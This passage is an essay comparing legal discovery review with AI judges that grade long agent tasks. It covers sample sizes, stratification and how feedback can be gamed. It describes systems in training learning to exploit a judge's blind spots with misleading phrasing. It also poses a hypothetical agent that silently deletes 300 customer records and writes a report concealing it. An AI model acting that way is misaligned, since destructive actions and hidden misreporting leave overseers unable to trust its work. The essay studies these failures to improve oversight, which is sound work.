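It is probably truer of long tasks such as PaperBench, where grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours. It is also hard to get the same experts back. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on the decisions of European executives, points out that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Its organisers lose access to the original experts over time, so they can't easily add newer models without repeating the whole study. A developer can rerun an AI judge as long as that version exists.

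The high cost of expert judgment explains why developers want a substitute, but it isn't evidence that the substitute works. In law, the proportionality rule gave courts a reason to consider cost, but AI developers have no such rule. They can reply that experts would not have judged every long task anyway. Without an AI judge, developers would have to train on short tasks and tasks that a program can check, much as lawyers used search terms when they couldn't afford to read every document.

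### 2. The fair comparison is ordinary human practice

Discovery law doesn't require perfection, and ordinary review falls well short of it. Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis of the Redgrave data lists studies in which the overlap between professional reviewers ranges from 16% to 35%. They say that disagreement on this scale doesn't make either review unreasonable. It would have been strange to require perfection of TAR when no team of lawyers could achieve it.

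The same comparison can be made for long tasks. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. By this standard, the grader is somewhat worse than human experts, but not by enough to rule out using it.

But a machine that matches one person can't replace many people, because different people make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the answers of 32 language models with the spread of human answers on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Averaging all 32 models came about as close to the human spread as averaging two to four randomly chosen people. They extrapolated that even an unlimited number of models of the same kind would come no closer than four people.

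These were short questions with fixed answers, so the numbers may not hold for reports that take hours to judge. In panels of five or seven judges, Li and colleagues replaced at most two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. The variety of the panel's errors rose by between 25% and 56%, and its accuracy rose slightly. Developers can therefore improve a panel of AI judges by choosing models that make different mistakes, but they still shouldn't count a unanimous verdict from 32 judges as 32 separate opinions.

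### 3. A blind sample reveals the errors at a bearable cost

Lawyers could usually afford this, though the results were less precise than many of them thought. For long tasks, the cost depends on what the developer wants to know.

If 1% of agents' reports contain a certain flaw, such as an invented source, and an AI judge catches about 80% of those flawed reports, experts would have to judge a random sample of about 24,600 reports to estimate the share the judge catches to within five percentage points. A sample of that size would contain about 246 flawed reports, the same number of responsive documents that lawyers would need.

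| Time for each judgment | Hours for 24,600 judgments |
|---|---|
| About a minute (55 documents an hour) | 450 |
| One hour | 24,600 |
| Seven hours | 172,000 |
| Twenty hours | 492,000 |

The legal version takes one lawyer less than three months. At seven hours each, the same number of judgments takes one person 86 years.

Seven hours is a pessimistic assumption for many tasks, because it is the average time professionals took to do a GDPval task, and experts compared two finished pieces of work in a little over an hour. But finding a hidden flaw may require going through the work step by step, which can take nearly as long as doing it. Even at one hour each, the sample takes about 55 times as long as it does for documents. And 246 is enough only if the judge's true catch rate is around 80%. Ahmadia and colleagues give a safer figure of 385, which is enough for any catch rate but would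 require 38,500 reports.

The cost is far lower if the developer only wants an average, such as the share of reports that experts would accept. The only limit on the share of human reviews an AI judge can save is then the squared correlation between its ratings and the experts'. In an example from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), a squared correlation of 0.7 and 2,000 AI ratings reduce the number of human reviews needed from 200 to 65. At seven hours per review, the experts would spend 455 hours instead of 1,400, which a large developer can afford.

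The same limit explains why it takes so many expert reviews to estimate how common a rare flaw is. Suppose the judge flags 5% of all reports and catches 80% of the flawed ones. Because the flaw is rare, most of the flags are false alarms, and the squared correlation between a flag and a real flaw is only about 0.12. Experts would still need to do at least 88% as many reviews as they would without the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using for statistics when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

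Good agreement doesn't remove the need for a sample either. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real AI judge had "substantial agreement" with human raters by the usual measure, yet a statistical test on its raw scores produced a convincing but false finding. In his simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because a very consistent judge makes even a small bias look statistically significant.

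A developer could settle for a rougher check instead of a full measurement. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a rule of thumb that if 300 randomly chosen items contain no flaws, the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Checking 300 reports that the judge has passed would take 2,100 hours, at seven hours each. If the judge caught nothing, about 1% of passed reports would be flawed, and a sample of 300 would contain no flawed reports only 5% of the time. If it caught half of the flaws, that would happen 22% of the time. A sample with no flawed reports would therefore be enough to rule out a judge that catches nothing, but not one that catches half of the flaws.

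### Making the sample cheaper

Developers could reduce the 172,000 hours by sampling more cleverly, judging only parts of each task, or giving the human checker an AI assistant.

If 10,000 of a million agent runs are flawed, and the judge flags 50,000 runs, including 8,000 of the flawed ones, then stratified sampling, as in the Broiler Chicken protocol, would sample the flagged and unflagged runs separately. Even with the best division of effort between the two groups, this reduces the number of judgments only from 24,600 to about 22,800. Almost all the judgments are still needed for the 950,000 unflagged runs, because the 2,000 flawed runs that the judge missed are scattered among them.

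Stratifying helps much more if the judge's scores also show which unflagged runs are doubtful. Suppose another 50,000 runs with middling scores contain 1,800 of the 2,000 missed flaws, and the last 900,000 contain 200. Experts could then concentrate on the doubtful runs and would need about 7,300 judgments in all, a 70% reduction.

That saving requires checking only a very small share of the judge's most confident verdicts. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on existing collections of human judgments. They found that checking more cases in some strata and fewer in others can reduce error, but can also increase it when people's judgments vary on some of the confidently scored cases. They recommend starting with a simpler design that samples each stratum in proportion to its size. For estimating average quality, this design captured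 most of the benefit of using the scores, and the best fixed statistical correction added only 1% to 5%. For the rare flaw in this example, though, the simpler design would still require about 23,200 judgments.

In the cheaper design, experts read about 3,600 of the 900,000 runs the judge was surest about. If the judge had passed 200 flawed runs in that group, the experts would probably find one or none of them, and each one found would count as 250 in the estimate. If the judge had passed 2,000, the margin of error would grow from five points to about nine.

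Judging only parts of a task saves time if experts know which parts could contain a flaw, but not if they choose the parts at random. Suppose experts divide a seven-hour judgment into 14 half-hour checks, and each flawed run goes wrong in one place. A random part is then one-fourteenth as likely to contain a flaw as a whole run, so experts need 14 times as many checks, each taking one-fourteenth of the time, and the total time stays the same. If the flaw can occur only in two of the 14 parts, such as the final test and the report of its result, experts need an hour per run and 24,600 hours altogether.

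When a rubric splits a judgment into parts, each part also has to make sense on its own, and mistakes on the parts carry into the final verdict. If an expert is right about each of 14 parts 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all 14 answers are right for 49% of tasks. A rubric can therefore make each question easier without making the whole judgment more reliable.

The best evidence on AI help comes from default judgments, a legal task outside discovery. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant the other side a default judgment after checking that its papers are in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for checking debt cases in Los Angeles. It divides seven legal requirements into smaller questions and answers each one, with quotations from the court papers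 that the user can check. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant spent 26% less time on each requirement and were 6% more accurate than those without it.

A 26% saving would reduce 172,000 hours to about 128,000. But the assistant showed its answer along with the evidence, so the checkers were no longer judging blind. They caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted wrong answers where unaided students were right. The improvement also came more from reducing false alarms than from finding more defects. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two experiments on human oversight of AI, likewise concludes that it is hard to help people judge the output of a system they know is usually but not always right.

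Developers might keep most of the time savings without showing checkers a verdict. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints saved 30% of the time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time. Highlighting can still steer a checker away from the passage that matters, so an assistant that misses the same things as the judge would make the judge look better than it is. The savings are also less certain for open-ended work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyses AI-assisted auditing with multiple-choice questions and known answers, and assumes that the AI checker behaves consistently.

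| Method | Judgments | Hours each | Total hours | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of whole tasks | 24,600 | 7 | 172,000 | Experts recognise the flaw |
| Stratified sample | 7,300 | 7 | 51,000 | The judge's scores place nearly all flaws among doubtful runs |
| Two parts of 14 | 24,600 | 1 | 24,600 | The flaw occurs and is visible in those parts |
| AI help | 24,600 | 5.2 | 128,000 | The help doesn't change what experts notice |
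| All three | 7,300 | 0.74 | 5,400 | All of the above |

Together the three methods would cut the work by 97%, to less than three years for one person. But their assumptions tend to fail together, because each method directs attention to where a person or program already expects a flaw. If a flaw is of an unexpected kind, the judge could give it a good score, it could lie outside the chosen parts, and the assistant could miss it. The estimate would then be wrong despite its precision.

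### 4. The things judged don't adapt to the judge

In most lawsuits, people wrote the documents years before anyone trained a classifier on them. An email can be misleading, but it doesn't change after the software rejects it, so the software's decisions can't make a validation sample out of date.

Training with AI feedback differs from legal review because the system changes in response to the AI judge's verdicts and can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A weaker form of this problem occurs even without training. If a developer tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one the judge rates highest, the developer will tend to pick a version whose faults the judge misses.

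The legal precedent fits reasonably well when developers use an AI judge on systems that don't adapt to it, for example to sort a finished system's past work or to compare two systems that never had contact with the judge. During training, the system can adapt to the judge, so a single human-reviewed sample isn't enough. Ten samples of 200 tasks, at seven hours per task, would take 14,000 hours of human review. That would track average quality, but finding rare flaws would require much larger samples each time.

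### 5. Someone with an opposed interest can challenge the result

In discovery, the requesting party has an obvious reason to challenge the review, because it wants the documents that the review missed. It often can't see the figures it needs to do so, as the plaintiffs in *Schulte* found. Still, a producing party has to expect questions, and Lewis and colleagues note that courts have penalised parties for missing accuracy targets they had stated.

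Having an opponent doesn't guarantee close scrutiny, however. *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* quotes a warning from two law professors, David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach, that automated discovery "might breed more abuse" and be harder to oversee than human review. In a mock hearing at a 2026 legal technology conference, lawyers argued over the use of Relativity aiR before Andrew Peck, the judge in *Da Silva Moore*. According to Legal IT Insider's *Comment* (2026), he held that validation statistics were enough for approval. If judges in real cases took the same view, challengers would have to attack the statistics, which is difficult without access to the sample.

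Default judgments give some idea of what happens when no opponent appears. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Los Angeles court, whose attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted one and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment, while another 10% had defects that justified a smaller award. The audit had no contested cases for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of these errors an opponent would have prevented. But several were errors that a defendant's lawyer would look for, such as a claim filed too late.

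AI feedback is closer to the default judgment than to discovery. The developer usually builds the system, chooses the judge, draws the sample and reports the score. Customers may suspect the score is too high, but they rarely have the agent's records or a right to ask for them.

A developer has better incentives than a producing party in one respect. A company that fails to find a damaging email may win its case, but a developer that trains on bad verdicts gets a worse product. The developer therefore has a good reason to check its training judge honestly, and a weaker reason to publish the results. It could also create an opponent by paying outside experts for each serious error they find in work the judge has passed. The experts would need the full record of each run, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which errors count.

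### 6. An error stays within one case

When a TAR review goes wrong, the damage is mostly limited to one lawsuit, because the next case has different documents, a different request and newly labelled examples. Generative AI review already weakens this protection, since many firms may use the same language model in unrelated cases. If the model consistently misclassifies a certain kind of chat message, the same error will affect all of those cases.

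Errors spread further through AI feedback than through legal document review. If an AI judge gives high scores to confident but unsupported conclusions, a system trained on those scores can learn to produce them, and that system may then write millions of reports. Developers may also use it to judge the next system.

A shared error is easier to fix than thousands of separate ones because a single correction can repair it everywhere. A firm can't easily retrain every contract lawyer in the country, but a developer can change its AI judge in a day. The developer may still have to retrain the systems that learned from the old judge, and it can't recall the work they have already done. Somebody also has to discover the error first, which is harder when the people checking the work rely on the same model.

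### A rare fault hidden in an agent's run

Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up its customer records and report on sales. Early in the run the agent deletes 300 records because it can't read their dates. It handles the remaining records correctly and writes a clear report that contains no sign of the deletion.

Document review has no close equivalent to a long task, since a reviewer normally has the whole document in view. But discovery is starting to involve long tasks as agents take over searching and classifying. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) describes how one early misclassification can affect what an agent searches for next and eventually carry into hundreds of later decisions. Precision and recall don't show where the error began because they measure only the final results.

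If one run in a thousand has the deletion fault, a random sample of 200 runs has an 18% chance of including a faulty run. Even then, an expert who reads only the sales report will miss the fault. The blind sample works here only if it is large and the experts read the full record of each run, which makes it too expensive.

*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration* proposes checks at each stage of the run, with a lawyer stepping in when the system is too uncertain. These checks would catch a deletion the agent was unsure about. They would be less likely to catch a confident mistake, and the paper warns that language models often give fluent and confident reasons for wrong classifications.

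Engineers could run a cheaper test by planting the fault themselves. They could take 246 sound runs, delete some records from each and count how many deletions the judge catches. They would know the right answers in advance, so no expert would have to search 24,600 runs for natural examples. The result would be reliable only for faults that resemble the planted ones, and it would not measure how often faults occur.

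### Two experts who disagree about a long report

Suppose two economists read an agent's 60-page report on a proposed tax. One thinks the report's caution is a strength, while the other thinks it avoids the question, even though neither has overlooked anything.

Such a disagreement is manageable in discovery because a lawyer adopts a reasonable interpretation of the request, signs the response and has to defend it if the other side objects. The comparison with ordinary practice is most convincing here, because an AI judge that agrees with one of the economists has not made a mistake that a careful human judge would have avoided.

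But somebody still has to choose a standard, and the formulas for sample size don't help make that choice. Kim's calculation, for example, assumes that human ratings are the gold standard. If the developer uses one economist's verdicts as rewards, the system will learn to write reports that suit that economist. The economist's preferences would then affect everything the system writes, whereas a lawyer's interpretation applies to one production.

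Measuring agreement with a single expert also rewards a judge for ignoring the minority view. Suppose six of ten economists prefer a cautious report and four prefer a bold one. A judge that always chooses the cautious report agrees with a randomly chosen economist 60% of the time, while one that chooses it 60% of the time, matching the economists' split, agrees only 52% of the time. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their panel with the full spread of human answers. Doing the same for long reports would require several experts per report. With five experts spending seven hours each, 200 reports would take 7,000 expert hours.

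### Emails whose authors used code words

In the last case, several managers at rival companies fix prices by email and call their meetings "book club". Of a million emails, 40 are part of this scheme. They resemble social chat, so the classifier gives them low scores throughout the review.

If 10,000 emails are responsive, missing all 40 lowers recall by only 0.4 percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues recognise that continuous active learning may never reach documents it always scores low, and recommend sampling those documents from time to time. But if the 40 emails are among 950,000 unread ones, a sample of 2,000 has only about an 8% chance of containing one. Even if it did, the lawyer who read that email might not understand the code either.

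So the blind sample fails in legal discovery as well, and a team of human reviewers would probably have missed the emails too. Knowledge from outside the review can expose them. A former employee may explain the code, or a rival's files may contain a less carefully worded message. The requesting party has a strong incentive to look for such clues and to demand a new search when it finds one.

The managers were hiding from people, and they finished writing long before the review began, so once the lawyers know what "book club" means, they can search for it and find the rest. A system in training, however, can change in response to the correction. If developers teach the judge to reject one misleading phrase, further training may favour another that the judge doesn't yet recognise, and the developers will have to find the new phrase without a former employee to explain it.
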